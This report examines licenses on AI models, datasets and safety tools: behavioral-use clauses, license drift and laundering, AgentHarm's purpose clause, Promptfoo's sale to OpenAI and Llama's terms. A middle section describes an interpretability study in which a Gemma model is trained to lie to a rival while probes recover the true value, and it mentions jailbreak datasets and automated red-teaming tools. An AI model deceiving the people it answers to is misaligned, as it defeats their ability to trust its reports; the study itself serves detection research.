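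The share had fallen by May 2025, when 12.1% of models had a license with behavioral-use clauses and 61.5% had an open-source license, according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*. The researchers examined 1.7 million models, of which almost 650,000 had a license. The percentages must refer to the licensed models, because 61.5% of 1.7 million is more than 650,000.

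| | January 2024 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with a declared license | 174,163 | About 650,000 | 3.7 times as many |
| Models with behavioral-use clauses | 45,266 | About 79,000 | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with behavioral-use clauses | 26.0% | 12.1% | Down by about half |

The 2024 column adds the Llama 2 license to the RAILs because the 2025 count includes both. Between the two dates, the number of licensed models grew by roughly 476,000, and models with behavioral-use clauses accounted for about 7% of that growth. The researchers describe adoption as increasing, which is true of the number of models with these clauses, but their share of all licensed models fell.

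Both counts come from people who promote these licenses. McDuff and Contractor, who helped propose behavioral-use licensing in 2022, worked on each. Their support may explain why they emphasize growth, but the data are public and other researchers can repeat the counts.

An outside team found a higher share. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) classed 19.0% of 605,367 licensed models as having machine-learning licenses in April 2025. The two teams counted mostly the same models a few weeks apart, so the gap probably comes from how they sorted the licenses. Jewitt and colleagues' category covers licenses written for machine learning, which often, but not always, restrict use.

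### The most downloaded models

A count of repositories gives an abandoned experiment the same weight as a model that millions of people use. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, weighted licenses by downloads instead. They took the 200 most downloaded models of every week from June 2020 to August 2025. This gave them 2,875 models, which together accounted for about half of all downloads from the site. Licenses with an acceptable use policy covered 14.5% of downloads in 2023 and 9.7% in both 2024 and 2025. (Their discussion lists "use-condition licenses" among the things that increased, which doesn't match these figures.)

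Gated access was even rarer, at about 3.6% of downloads in 2025. Nearly a third of downloads that year were of models with no documented license.

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on January 11, 2026, and found an acceptable use policy for 106 of them, or 21.2%. Most of these policies were part of a custom license, such as Llama's, and the rest were Google's separate policy for Gemma. They did not count Alibaba's Qwen models, because the models' licenses and documentation never mention Alibaba's usage policy. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so including them would have raised the share to about 40%.

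| Date | What the percentage is a share of | What counts as restricted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 174,163 licensed models | RAILs, without Llama 2 | 24.0% |
| April 2025 | 605,367 licensed models | Licenses written for machine learning | 19.0% |
| May 2025 | About 650,000 licensed models | Any license with behavioral-use clauses | 12.1% |
| January to August 2025 | Downloads of popular models | Licenses with an acceptable use policy | 9.7% |
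| January 2026 | The 500 most downloaded models, with or without a license | An acceptable use policy, in the license or separate | 21.2% |

The last figure is higher than the two above it, but it doesn't show that restricted licenses became more common again. The 500 most popular models include many from large companies, while the whole site includes hundreds of thousands of small variations by individuals. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* that companies choose AI-specific licenses more often than individuals do. The 2026 count also weights the 500 models equally, whereas Longpre and colleagues give more weight to models with more downloads.

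The clearest conclusion is that the share of licensed models with behavioral-use clauses fell between early 2024 and spring 2025. The first and third rows support this, and they are the only rows that come from the same researchers using similar methods.

### Developers who changed their licenses

Some of the best-known developers have dropped restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek put use restrictions in the license for its V3 model, then released R1 under the MIT license. Chae and colleagues say DeepSeek's own license covers all its models except the smaller ones distilled from R1. This is correct for V3 but not for R1.

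DeepSeek's change also weakens the restrictions on V3. Someone who objects to them, or plans to do something they forbid, can use R1 instead.

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, had a different reason to change the license for Dolma, a large collection of training text. It first released Dolma under its own ImpACT license, which has behavioral-use clauses, and later moved it to an open data license that requires only attribution. According to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, this change let the institute release its OLMo models, trained on Dolma, under Apache 2.0. An owner who restricts a dataset may therefore have to restrict every model built on it, or explain why the dataset's terms don't apply to them.

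Not every change went in this direction. Stable Diffusion started under a RAIL, moved to an open-source license and then returned to a RAIL. Google's Gemma models still came with a prohibited use policy in the January 2026 sample. Microsoft releases its Phi models under open-source licenses but asks users in the documentation to obey the law and take care in high-risk settings.

*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* attributes the switching to uncertainty about clauses that nobody has standardized or tested in court. That is plausible, but competition could also explain the switching. A developer whose rivals use MIT or Apache may lose users by adding terms that a company's lawyers have to review.

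### Restrictions on source code

Most of the counted licenses apply to models, but much safety research software is code. The best evidence of demand for behavioral-use clauses for code comes from the web-based RAIL license generator run by McDuff, Contractor and two colleagues. Every license it produces includes ten mandatory restrictions, and users can add up to fifteen more.

Between March 13, 2024, and May 16, 2025, people generated 308 licenses, excluding obvious tests. More than half covered models and nearly half covered source code, with some covering both. People added the most optional restrictions to licenses for models and the fewest to those for source code. Research-only licenses were the most popular type.

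People who visit such a license generator already want restrictions, so the results can't show how many developers want them overall. A generated license may never be attached to a release, though the researchers name several projects that used one, including some in autonomous driving and medical analysis. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether the interest in restricting code reflects a wider need.

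Such licenses appear to be very rare in practice. Jewitt and colleagues (2025) scanned GitHub repositories that use Hugging Face models and found 513,561 licenses, of which only 995, or 0.2%, were machine-learning licenses. Permissive licenses made up 90.6%. A team that put a RAIL on an interpretability library would be asking most users to accept terms they had never seen on code.

An AI safety project that wanted a behavioral-use license would have to write the most important clause itself, a limit on research that makes models more capable. McDuff and colleagues sorted the restrictions in seven well-known licenses into 22 kinds, covering subjects such as discrimination, disinformation and weapons, and none of them limits that research.

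### License drift between models

License drift is the loss or change of license terms as people reuse a dataset or model. It is easiest to see in fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data. The new model contains an altered copy of the original model's weights, so if the original license has a pass-on clause, the new model should carry the same restrictions.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compared the licenses of models and their fine-tuned versions across 320,065 pairs. The license differed in 14.98% of pairs, or about 48,000. The changes were mostly from Gemma, Llama and OpenRAIL licenses to permissive or copyleft ones. When a fine-tuned version of a Gemma-licensed model had a different license, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, although Google's terms require anyone who shares a derivative to include the Gemma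 agreement.

The 85% figure doesn't measure how often restrictions survive fine-tuning, because many of the original models had permissive licenses and so had no restriction to lose. On the other hand, some of the license changes were between two permissive licenses, so they removed no restriction either.

Laufer and colleagues suspect that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement. Carelessness could produce the same pattern. About 30% of the derivative models have documentation labeled as automatically generated, which suggests that some developers never thought about the license. Confusion may contribute too. In the license discussions that Wang and colleagues read on GitHub and Hugging Face, questions about licenses made up 21.1% of the discussions about language models but only 3.6% of those about ordinary software.

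In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) studied 317,133 language models and found that more than half had no license information, which hides some of the license changes between models. They examined the sequences of licenses that appear as one model is derived from another, and judged 34.8% of the patterns incompatible. About a fifth of these conflicts involved a change from an AI-specific license with restrictions to an ordinary one. Predicting the missing licenses from each model's configuration file and tags more than doubled the number of traceable sequences, but raised the incompatible share only to 36.8%. If the predictions are right, models without license labels seem to have conflicts about as often as the rest.

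### From models into applications

In a 2025 audit of license drift, Jewitt and colleagues reported that 35.5% of model-to-application transitions dropped restrictive terms. They began with 9,112 models that had more than 20 likes on Hugging Face and searched GitHub for Python files containing the models' names. They analyzed the structure of each file to confirm that the code loads the model and doesn't just mention it in a comment. They then used a scanner to identify the licenses in each repository.

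The team obtained 362,424 links between a model and an application with known licenses. Under its rules, 128,568 of them (35.5%) had a conflict. In 84.9% of the conflicts, the model had a machine-learning license and the application had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of machine-learning licenses reappeared in the application.

The conflict rate depends heavily on the compatibility rules used. It was 3.2% under a table of compatible licenses from the European Commission's licensing tool and 1.1% under a table from an earlier study. Jewitt and colleagues explain that the older tables were not designed for AI licenses. Most of the conflicts involve AI licenses, so this probably accounts for much of the gap.

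A more serious problem is that an application can use a model without containing a copy of it. Often the code includes only the model's name, and the program downloads the weights from Hugging Face when it runs. A developer who puts an MIT license on that code is licensing their own work, and the weights still come from a page with the original license. BLOOM's pass-on clause, for example, applies to people who distribute or host the model or a derivative, so it doesn't apply to someone who only publishes a program that names BLOOM.

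Many of the 128,568 conflicts may therefore not violate any license. Still, a user who reads only the application's license gets no warning about the model's restrictions. The violation is clearer if the application's developer packages the weights with the code or runs the model as a public service without the required terms. Jewitt and colleagues did not separate these cases from programs that only load a model by name. They estimate that developers could fix 86.4% of the conflicts by choosing a compatible license for the application.

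Wang and colleagues' system flagged at least one license conflict in 52% of the supply chains they studied, but that total is hard to interpret because they count a combination of MIT and Apache 2.0 as a conflict. They reported 60 specific problems to developers. At the time of writing, developers had confirmed 11, of which they had fixed 8. Six of the confirmed problems involved AI-specific licenses, including Llama 2's. The other 49 reports were unconfirmed, which could mean that the developers disagreed or hadn't answered.

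### Missing license texts

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked whether repositories labeled with a license also contained its text. They selected chains in which a dataset, a model trained on it and an application using that model were all labeled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD. In each repository, they looked for at least 90% of the license's text.

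One study found that 96.5% of the 1,015 datasets and 95.8% of the 4,077 models lacked the license text, compared with 8.1% of the 16,408 applications. The difference probably reflects habits on GitHub, where projects normally include a file called LICENSE, and on Hugging Face, where users select a license name for the model's documentation page. Large organizations did no better. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent ones, only seven included both the license text and a copyright notice. One dataset without the text was Anthropic's hh-rlhf, a collection of human judgments for training models to be helpful and harmless.

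The February 2026 audit covers only permissive licenses, so it doesn't show how often the text of a RAIL is missing. Omitting the text would do more damage with a RAIL. A developer who sees the label "MIT" can look up a short standard text that many already know, but the label "OpenRAIL" doesn't identify which uses the owner forbids, because the list varies between versions. The omission would also weaken any contract claim.

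Even when a model included both a license text and a copyright notice, applications that used it rarely reproduced the notice. The team found 2,104 links from such models to applications, and the application reproduced the notice in 5.75% of them. Many of these applications may not have been required to, since some only load the model.

### License laundering

In July 2026, the same research group traced licenses from dataset to application in *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), following 232,270 chains through 3,120 datasets, 5,556 models and 24,076 applications. They use "license laundering" to mean either assigning a definite license to a work based on something with no declared license, or replacing one kind of license with another.

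In the sample, 62.3% of the chains had at least one link with no declared license. The top 10% of unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of the cases in which a model with a definite license follows an unlicensed dataset. ImageNet-1K, a standard image-recognition dataset, has no declared license, but 208 of the 243 models in the sample that were trained on it have one.

The remaining 87,639 chains had a license at every stage, and 37.5% of them lost at least one kind of license between stages. The table shows how often two kinds survived each step.

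| Kind of license | From dataset to model | From model to application |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning, such as OpenRAIL or Llama | 55.8% | 4.2% |
| Copyleft, such as the GPL | 0.9% | 39.0% |

Model developers, who know machine-learning licenses, keep them moderately often when they reuse others' work, but application developers almost never do. For example, of the 321 applications that use StarCoder, BigCode's code-writing model, and declare a license, 314 have no machine-learning license. Application developers keep the GPL more often, perhaps because software developers have known it for decades and have tools that check for it.

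Permissive licenses survived from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, while every license type with stronger conditions survived in less than 7%. The comparison is biased toward permissive licenses because most applications have one anyway, so a developer who ignores a dataset's MIT license can still appear to have preserved it.

The 4.2% in this study is about ten times the 0.4% in the 2025 audit, but the increase isn't evidence of progress because the later sample includes only models whose owners say what data they used. Owners do this for just 7.1% of models on Hugging Face, and Jewitt and colleagues don't know whether these owners take more or less care with licenses than others.

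### One dataset's restrictions

Wukong100m, a collection of images with Chinese captions, has a license that forbids commercial use and modified versions. In the July 2026 study, 89 models list it as training data. None of them has a license of that kind, so the restriction is lost between the dataset and the models trained on it.

Suppose a company wants to sell a photo-search program using one of those 89 models, and the model is labeled Apache 2.0. The company's lawyer sees that Apache allows commercial use and approves the model. The engineers write a program that loads it and publish their code under MIT. A customer who checks both licenses finds MIT on the program and Apache on the model. To discover the dataset's ban on commercial use, someone has to read the model's list of training data and then open the dataset's page. Most models on Hugging Face don't have such a list.

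The company may not have done anything unlawful. Training on the images may be fair use in the United States, and a model that stores no recognizable images may not count as a modified version of the dataset. But the dataset's owner wanted to prevent commercial use, and the people making the commercial decision never saw the license.

A safety dataset could lose its restriction in the same way. A lab might publish a set of attack prompts under a RAIL that permits only safety research. Another developer might then train a model on the prompts to write new ones and label the model Apache 2.0, and a third person might build a program around it. If the two steps were independent, the restriction would survive in about 2% of such chains, based on the rates in the table (55.8% of 4.2%). In the other 98%, the program's users would see no sign of the lab's restriction.

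The lab could reduce the risk by releasing the prompts only to approved researchers who sign an agreement. Jewitt and colleagues advise owners who need compliance to combine a license with contracts or gated access. An approved researcher could still train and release the model, but the lab would know who had received the data.

### What the audits cannot detect

All these audits compare labels or texts, so they can't show whether anyone used a model in a forbidden way. The 314 applications that dropped StarCoder's license might all be harmless programming assistants. If one of them wrote malware, which the license forbids, the audit would record it the same way as the others, and it would count an application that wrote malware but kept the license file as a success.

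The reverse error is also possible. A developer may read a model's restrictions and obey all of them but forget to copy the license into the application's repository. The audit would count that license as lost even though the restrictions had worked.

The samples also consist only of public code, so they miss companies' internal use of restricted tools. Companies are the users whose behavior a license is most likely to affect.

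According to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, methods for checking how a license affects use are severely lacking. A code scanner can detect that a program includes restricted code, but not what the program's users do with it. The paper suggests a public system for reporting violations and ways to trace a model, such as a hidden fingerprint in its weights or a watermark in its outputs. These might help the owner of a model, but not the owner of an interpretability library, which leaves no trace in the models that people improve with it.

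## Which licenses interpretability and evaluation tools carry

Nearly all the best-known interpretability and evaluation tools have permissive licenses. Seeing this requires checking the tools individually, because the audits of Hugging Face count models and datasets of every kind and so can't show how safety researchers license their own tools.

The table lists 16 tools. Five are for interpretability, eight are for evaluation and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), and three are commercial platforms that companies use to test AI products. *AI Safety, Evals and Red-Teaming in 2026* (Kim, 2026) covers five of the same evaluation tools. The tools in the table were hand-picked from well-known ones. A permissive license may help a tool become well known, so lesser-known tools could carry more restrictions.

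| Tool | What it does | License | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Records and edits a language model's internal values | MIT | 2025 |
| SAELens | Trains sparse autoencoders, which split internal values into simpler features | MIT | 2025 |
| nnsight | Reads and changes internal values, including those of models on remote computers | MIT | 2025 |
| circuit-tracer | Traces which features lead to an output | MIT | 2025 |
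| Gemma Scope | Ready-made sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models | CC BY 4.0 | 2025 |
| Inspect | Runs evaluations of models and agents | MIT | 2025 |
| lm-evaluation-harness | Runs standard tests on language models | MIT | 2025 |
| garak | Scans a model for known weaknesses | Apache 2.0 | 2025 |
| PyRIT | Automates attacks that unfold over several messages | MIT | 2025 |
| Petri | Uses AI agents to probe a model for unwanted behavior | MIT | 2025 |
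| Promptfoo | Tests and attacks AI applications | MIT | March 2026 |
| HarmBench | Measures whether a model refuses harmful requests | MIT | 2026 |
| AgentHarm | Measures whether an agent carries out harmful tasks | MIT plus a clause on purpose | 2026 |
| Langfuse | Records and evaluates what AI applications do | MIT, except some enterprise features | 2026 |
| Arize Phoenix | Records and evaluates what AI applications do | Elastic License 2.0 | 2026 |
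| LangWatch | Records, evaluates and simulates AI agents | Apache 2.0, except some enterprise features | October 2026 |

Fourteen of the 16 tools let anyone use either the whole tool or its main features for any purpose. The exceptions are Phoenix, which restricts hosting, and AgentHarm, which restricts what it can be used for. Owners can change the terms for later versions, so the 2025 entries in particular may be out of date.

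A tool's license can matter less than it seems to if the tool depends on a model with stricter terms. Gemma Scope's CC BY license requires only attribution, but its autoencoders are of little use without Gemma 2, and people who download that model must accept Google's terms, including its prohibited use policy.

Permissive terms make it easy to build one safety test out of others. To build *Agent-SafetyBench*, a set of 2,000 test cases for agents, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2024) collected cases from six existing datasets, rewrote the unclear ones and removed near-duplicates. They also combined 50 harmful questions from the AdvBench dataset with 20 jailbreak templates. This reuse supplied 876 of the cases. The agent-safety datasets they list have MIT, Apache 2.0 or CC BY licenses, so combining them required little more than keeping notices and giving credit. If each dataset's license had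 defined "safety research" differently, users of the combined test would have had to satisfy every definition.

### Delayed-open licenses

No interpretability library or safety benchmark is known to have a delayed-open license. The closest candidate is VerifyWise, which mainly helps companies comply with AI regulations but includes a module for evaluating language models. One copy of VerifyWise's README and the software directory SourcePulse list its license as the Business Source License 1.1. Another copy of the README and OpenAlternative's *VerifyWise* entry for version 2.7.0 list the Affero GPL. The project has probably changed its license, but it is unclear which came first. Bluewave Labs' *EvalWise*, a small red-teaming tool, used the Affero GPL until its owner archived it in January 2026.

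In mid-November 2026, Finally FOSS listed the next ten releases due to convert from delayed-open to open-source licenses. They included a budgeting application, several data systems and a service for tracking cryptocurrency transactions, but no AI safety tool. Ten releases are too few to prove that no AI safety tool uses a delayed-open license.

The absence makes sense because these licenses protect sales, and most of the tools in the table have no sales to protect. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, created Inspect. Microsoft maintains PyRIT, Nvidia maintains garak, and Anthropic released Petri, but none of these companies depends on selling its tool. An academic who publishes an interpretability library usually wants other researchers to use and cite it. A two-year ban on competing services would bring in no money and would give cautious users a reason to choose another tool.

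### AgentHarm's clause on purpose

AgentHarm, developed by Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, is the clearest example of a safety tool with a behavioral-use clause. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentHarm's license as the MIT License with an added clause that restricts use to improving the safety and security of AI systems. The paper lists HarmBench, which also contains harmful requests, under the MIT License with no such clause.

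Choi and colleagues used both benchmarks to test a guard, a program that decides whether an AI system should accept a request. Their guard stores descriptions of past attacks alongside similar but harmless requests, so that it learns to block only the attacks. On AgentHarm, it refused 7% to 14% of harmless requests, compared with 28% to 85% for earlier guards. They state that this work complies with the clause, and it clearly seems to.

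Attack research is a harder case. Someone who invents a jailbreak might use AgentHarm to measure how well it works, then publish it before any developer has a defense. This may eventually improve security, but it helps attackers first. Andriushchenko and colleagues designed the benchmark to score attacks as well as defenses, so they presumably did not mean the clause to exclude this work. But a developer selling an agent with no safeguards could run the same test to advertise that the agent never refuses. The two uses differ only in purpose, which is hard for an owner to check.

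The clause also seems to rule out some harmless uses. Each harmful task in AgentHarm has a harmless counterpart. For example, the agent must order a fake passport in one task and report a lost passport to a consulate in its counterpart. A company might want to train an agent on the harmless tasks to improve its use of several tools in sequence. The clause appears to forbid this because it would improve the agent's capabilities rather than its safety.

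AgentHarm offers criminals little, even without its license clause, because all its tools are imitations. If an agent searches the dark web for a passport forger, the search function returns invented addresses, and no email leaves the computer. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the tasks as relatively easy and say they do not amount to dangerous capabilities in themselves. The main danger is that someone uses the tasks to train or select agents that carry out malicious requests. Such a person could write similar tasks, but matching this set would take work. The team wrote the questions by hand, had a second person review each one, and found that language models produced unrealistic tasks when asked to write them.

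Because the tasks were made by hand, their owners can rely on copyright as well as contract to enforce the clause, which gives it better legal support than most behavioral-use clauses have.

Researchers often list their datasets in a table with a word or two for each license. Anyone who shortens "MIT with an additional clause" to "MIT" leaves out the clause with the only restriction, and readers who know the standard MIT License will have no reason to open the license file.

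AgentHarm's license limits its harmful tasks to safety work. The UK institute did not put the same clause on Inspect, the software that runs AgentHarm, so people can use Inspect for anything. The restriction therefore matches the risk fairly closely and leaves thousands of unrelated evaluations unaffected.

### The Allen Institute's safety datasets

The Allen Institute for AI once released the Dolma text collection under its ImpACT license, which has behavioral-use clauses, but later dropped that license. Two of its safety datasets, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, now have open terms too. *HARC* (2026), a paper on how models represent harmfulness and refusal, lists both under ODC-BY, a data license that requires only attribution. WildGuardMix helps developers train filters for harmful prompts and responses, and WildJailbreak contains attempts to get around safeguards.

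The institute kept some control. In 2025, people who wanted to download either dataset from Hugging Face had to fill in a form and accept the institute's responsible use guidelines, and then received access automatically. Accepting the guidelines probably creates a contract with the person who clicks, but the license lets that person share the data with others who never saw the form. Compared with ImpACT, this arrangement makes the data easier to combine with other work, but copies are harder to control.

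Some safety datasets restrict commercial use instead. *HARC* lists PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of human judgments about helpful and harmful answers, under a noncommercial Creative Commons license. This restriction would be a poor way to prevent harm, since it lets a hobbyist train a model to prefer harmful answers for noncommercial purposes but requires a company to get separate permission before using the data to make its chatbot safer.

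### Commercial evaluation platforms

Langfuse, Phoenix and LangWatch come from companies that need income, so they might seem the most likely tools to carry delayed-open licenses. All three record what an AI application does and help developers score the results. A typical user checks whether a customer-service agent answers correctly, but the same software can record a safety test.

Phoenix restricts its users the most, because the Elastic License bans them from hosting it as a service for others. Its maker, Arize AI, says that Phoenix is free to run on one's own computers, has no locked features, and is "a fully open-source platform". The last claim is wrong by the Open Source Initiative's definition, which does not allow a hosting ban. Langfuse, a competitor, points this out on a page comparing the two products. The ban won't affect a safety researcher who runs Phoenix in a laboratory,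 but it will affect a nonprofit that wants to host it for small research groups.

On June 4, 2025, Langfuse announced that it was putting its remaining product features under the MIT License (Klingen, Rawert and Deichmann, 2025, *Doubling Down on Open Source*). Until then, customers who ran Langfuse themselves had needed a commercial license to have one language model grade another's answers, compare prompts in experiments, or organize human labeling. The founders said such features had become standard in the market, and they hoped to gain trust, feedback and users. At the time, people were running more than 8,000 active copies of Langfuse on their own servers.

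Others followed:

- In November 2025, Agenta's *Launch Week #2 Day 4* (2025) announced that its evaluation features were moving to the MIT License.
- In May 2026, Draisma (2026), in *The Whole Platform Is Now Open Source*, announced the move of LangWatch's main features to Apache 2.0. In October 2024, the software index Ecosyste.ms had listed LangWatch's license only as "other".

Langfuse and LangWatch both charge for some features, including audit logs, control over how long data is kept, and tools for managing many employees' accounts. Under this model, called open core, part of the program is permanently open source and the rest is not open source. A delayed-open license, by contrast, reserves some uses of the whole program for a few years. Open core suits a fast-changing product because the company can give individual developers everything they need and charge large organizations for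 the features that only they want.

LangWatch keeps its open core and paid code in separate folders and identifies each source file's license in its first line, according to its *Open-core licensing*. The software also enforces part of this boundary. Without a valid license key, employees can't sign in through their company's central login system, even if an administrator has configured it. LangWatch keeps this login working after a license expires, because locking out a whole company over a late renewal would be worse than serving it free for a few days. This kind of key can be used to check whether a customer has paid, but not why they are evaluating a model.

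The division between free and paid features matters for safety. A small organization can use LangWatch to test an agent for free but has to pay for some of the tools for supervising it. The paid features include alerts about unusual activity and records that reveal tampering, which a company would want if it were worried about what its own agents were doing.

The review site "Is it really FOSS?" questions whether the open part of Langfuse is separate, arguing that the MIT-licensed code appears to rely on files under the commercial license. Langfuse replies that people can run the standard version without a key and without running the commercial code. Both claims can be true, since a program may need a file to be present even if it never runs the feature inside. This matters to anyone who wants to publish a modified version with only the MIT-licensed files.

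### One interpretability paper's models and code

The table gives the licenses of tools, but a study also needs models. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) lists the license of every important component of an interpretability study. The paper is about linear probes, simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal values. Some researchers hope a probe for truth could reveal when a model is lying.

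In Jayabahu's experiment, a model is given a secret value, 0 or 1, and is supposed to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained a Gemma model until it lied to the rival every time. A probe trained only on conversations with allies then ranked the secret values almost perfectly backward in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation ranked them perfectly, so the model still encoded the true value. The first probe could not distinguish the true value from the answer the model was supposed to give, because the two are always the same with an ally.

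| Component | License | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|
| Jayabahu's code | MIT | None |
| Main software libraries | Apache 2.0, BSD and similar | None |
| Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama 3.1 Community License | Meta's acceptable use policy |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma Terms of Use | Google's prohibited use policy |
| Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters | Qwen Research License | Noncommercial use only |

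Anyone may use the *HARC* code for any purpose, but someone who repeats the whole study has to follow four sets of model terms. Models in the same family can have different licenses. The smallest Qwen model in the study is limited to noncommercial use, while three larger ones have no such limit. *HARC* also used a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters, which it lists under another license.

A researcher could avoid the restricted models with some extra work. Jayabahu found nearly the same contrast between probes in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which has an Apache license, although the training needed a different reward scheme to work. A second finding would be harder to check without a restricted model. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B differently worded instructions to deceive, and training a new probe for each wording produced differences that a single fixed probe did not show. That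 experiment used only Llama, so another model might behave differently.

Jayabahu published the code and summary results but not the trained models or probes, so the release does not trigger Meta's and Google's terms for distributing modified models. Other people can redraw the figures on an ordinary computer, but they must retrain the deceptive models to check the experiment itself.

### Private questions, delays and computing power

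Owners of evaluations have stronger ways to limit access than a license, and many use them to prevent contamination, a problem separate from misuse. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions, so its score may reflect memorization instead of ability or good behavior.

AgentHarm's developers have kept 132 of its 440 tasks private. They run these only on their own deployment of a model, which keeps the tasks from the company that made it. If a model did much better on the public tasks than on the private ones, that would suggest contamination, but outsiders can't check the private scores. The public repository also contains a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that AI companies can use to find the file and remove it from their training data. Unlike withholding tasks, this works only if companies look for the string.

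LiveBench, a general test of language models, has held back its newest questions and published them after a later update, by which time there are newer ones. This is much stricter than a delayed-open license, which would leave the questions readable to programs that collect training data.

Scale AI's 2025 benchmark SWE-bench Pro tests models on programming problems from real software projects. Scale AI took the public problems from projects with strong copyleft licenses, such as the GPL, to try to prevent contamination, which occurs when models are trained on benchmark problems. The idea is that AI companies avoid training on such code because they fear having to release their own work under the same license.

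Copyleft may not do much to stop AI companies from training on the code in Scale AI's benchmark. If training is fair use, as the companies argue, they can ignore the license. The GPL also doesn't ban training, since it allows people to run and study the code for any purpose. Any deterrent comes from legal uncertainty, and the benchmark's users can't inspect a company's training data to check whether it includes the code. Scale AI also kept a set of problems private and obtained others from startups whose code had never been public.

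The computing cost of running a safety tool varies greatly. In September 2024, one run of AgentHarm's public test took about ten minutes and cost about $1 to $4 with OpenAI's GPT-4o or less than 25 cents with a smaller model, plus up to 50 cents for grading. Choi and colleagues used a machine with eight professional graphics cards for their guard. Jayabahu needed one data-center processor in the class of Nvidia's H200 for each run. A funded laboratory can afford to rent one, but a student who wants to repeat dozens of runs may not be able to. Computing costs limit access regardless of the user's purpose, and a well-funded company with bad intentions can pay them more easily than a careful student.

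### What happened when OpenAI bought Promptfoo

A tool's owner can change as well as its license. In early 2026, three companies that make software for testing or monitoring AI applications announced within eight weeks that they were being sold. The database company ClickHouse bought Langfuse in January and kept its MIT License, according to *Langfuse Acquired by ClickHouse*. On March 3, Helicone's founders announced that they were joining the documentation company Mintlify. Helicone's service would stay online in "maintenance mode", with fixes and support for new models, but *Two Acquisitions Deep, Two Still Standing* notes that the announcement did not mention the future of the open-source project.

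The third sale is the most important for safety testing. On March 9, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo, whose software automatically attacks AI applications, examines which attacks succeed and refines them. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that use AI agents, and promised to keep developing the open-source project. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reports a pledge to keep the current license and continue supporting existing customers. According to Promptfoo's website, its users included teams at Anthropic and Google, so OpenAI was buying a tool that its competitors used to test their own products.

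The MIT License gives OpenAI's competitors considerable protection. It has no end date and no clause that lets a new owner cancel it. Anthropic or Google can keep using the version they have, modify it in private, or publish a rival version. OpenAI could release a future version under different terms, but the MIT License would still cover the copies people already have.

However, the license does not oblige OpenAI to publish anything new. This is a serious limit for a red-teaming tool, because attacks go out of date as developers fix the weaknesses behind them. OpenAI could honor its pledge and still put its best new attacks into a paid product. It could also decide which outside contributions to accept, and give less attention to tests that make its own models look bad. There is no evidence that it has done so. OpenAI's documentation still describes Promptfoo as open source, and the company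 separately offers enterprise customers a managed service called OpenAI Red Teaming.

The MIT License also allows OpenAI to use the work of more than 248 Promptfoo contributors in a closed product, as long as it keeps their copyright and license notices. If the contributors had kept their copyrights and licensed their code only under the GPL, a copyleft license, OpenAI would have needed their permission to distribute a closed version containing it. But OpenAI could still have run that version as a hosted service without releasing the code.

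If OpenAI neglected the public code, a volunteer group could take it over without paying for the rights. But keeping a red-teaming tool current takes skilled people, and Promptfoo had raised about $23 million from investors before the sale. OpenAI's competitors have the money and an incentive to share the work. They could also use other open-source tools, such as garak and PyRIT, although these come from large AI companies too.

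A delayed-open license would have left Promptfoo's users in a weaker position. If Promptfoo had used the Business Source License with no additional use grant, a rival laboratory that tested every model with it before release might well have been making production use of it. In that case, after the sale the laboratory would have needed a commercial license from OpenAI to use any version whose change date had not passed. Under a four-year term, the versions it could use without one would have been at least four years old. Under the Functional Source License, the laboratory could have kept testing its own models, but nobody could have sold a competing service based on the latest version for two years.

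## The Llama licenses and who they shut out

Many interpretability methods need a model's weights, so the license on a popular open-weight model can affect more safety researchers than the license on any one tool. Meta's Llama models have been among the most popular. Jayabahu, for example, ran one deception experiment only on Llama. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* credits Llama 2, along with Google's Gemma and two DeepSeek models, with speeding up the adoption of behavioral-use clauses.

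Meta has changed the terms several times. The table shows the main differences. Multimodal models are those that take images as well as text.

| Version | Released | Who could get a license | Training other models on its outputs | Multimodal models in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | Approved researchers | Noncommercial research only | None released |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Anyone under the user limit | Forbidden for other large language models | None released |
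| Llama 3 | April 2024 | Same | Same | None released |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Same | Allowed if the new model's name begins with "Llama" | None released |
| Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | Same | Same | Rights withheld |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2024 | Same | Same | Rights withheld, but the only model is text-only |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Same | Same | Rights withheld, and every model is multimodal |

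From Llama 2 onward, every license also incorporates an acceptable use policy.

### The research-only release and the leak

Meta offered the first LLaMA models only to researchers who applied, and only for noncommercial work. In early March 2023, about a week after the announcement, someone posted the weights as a torrent on the message board 4chan. Meta told The Verge that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but defended its release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness.

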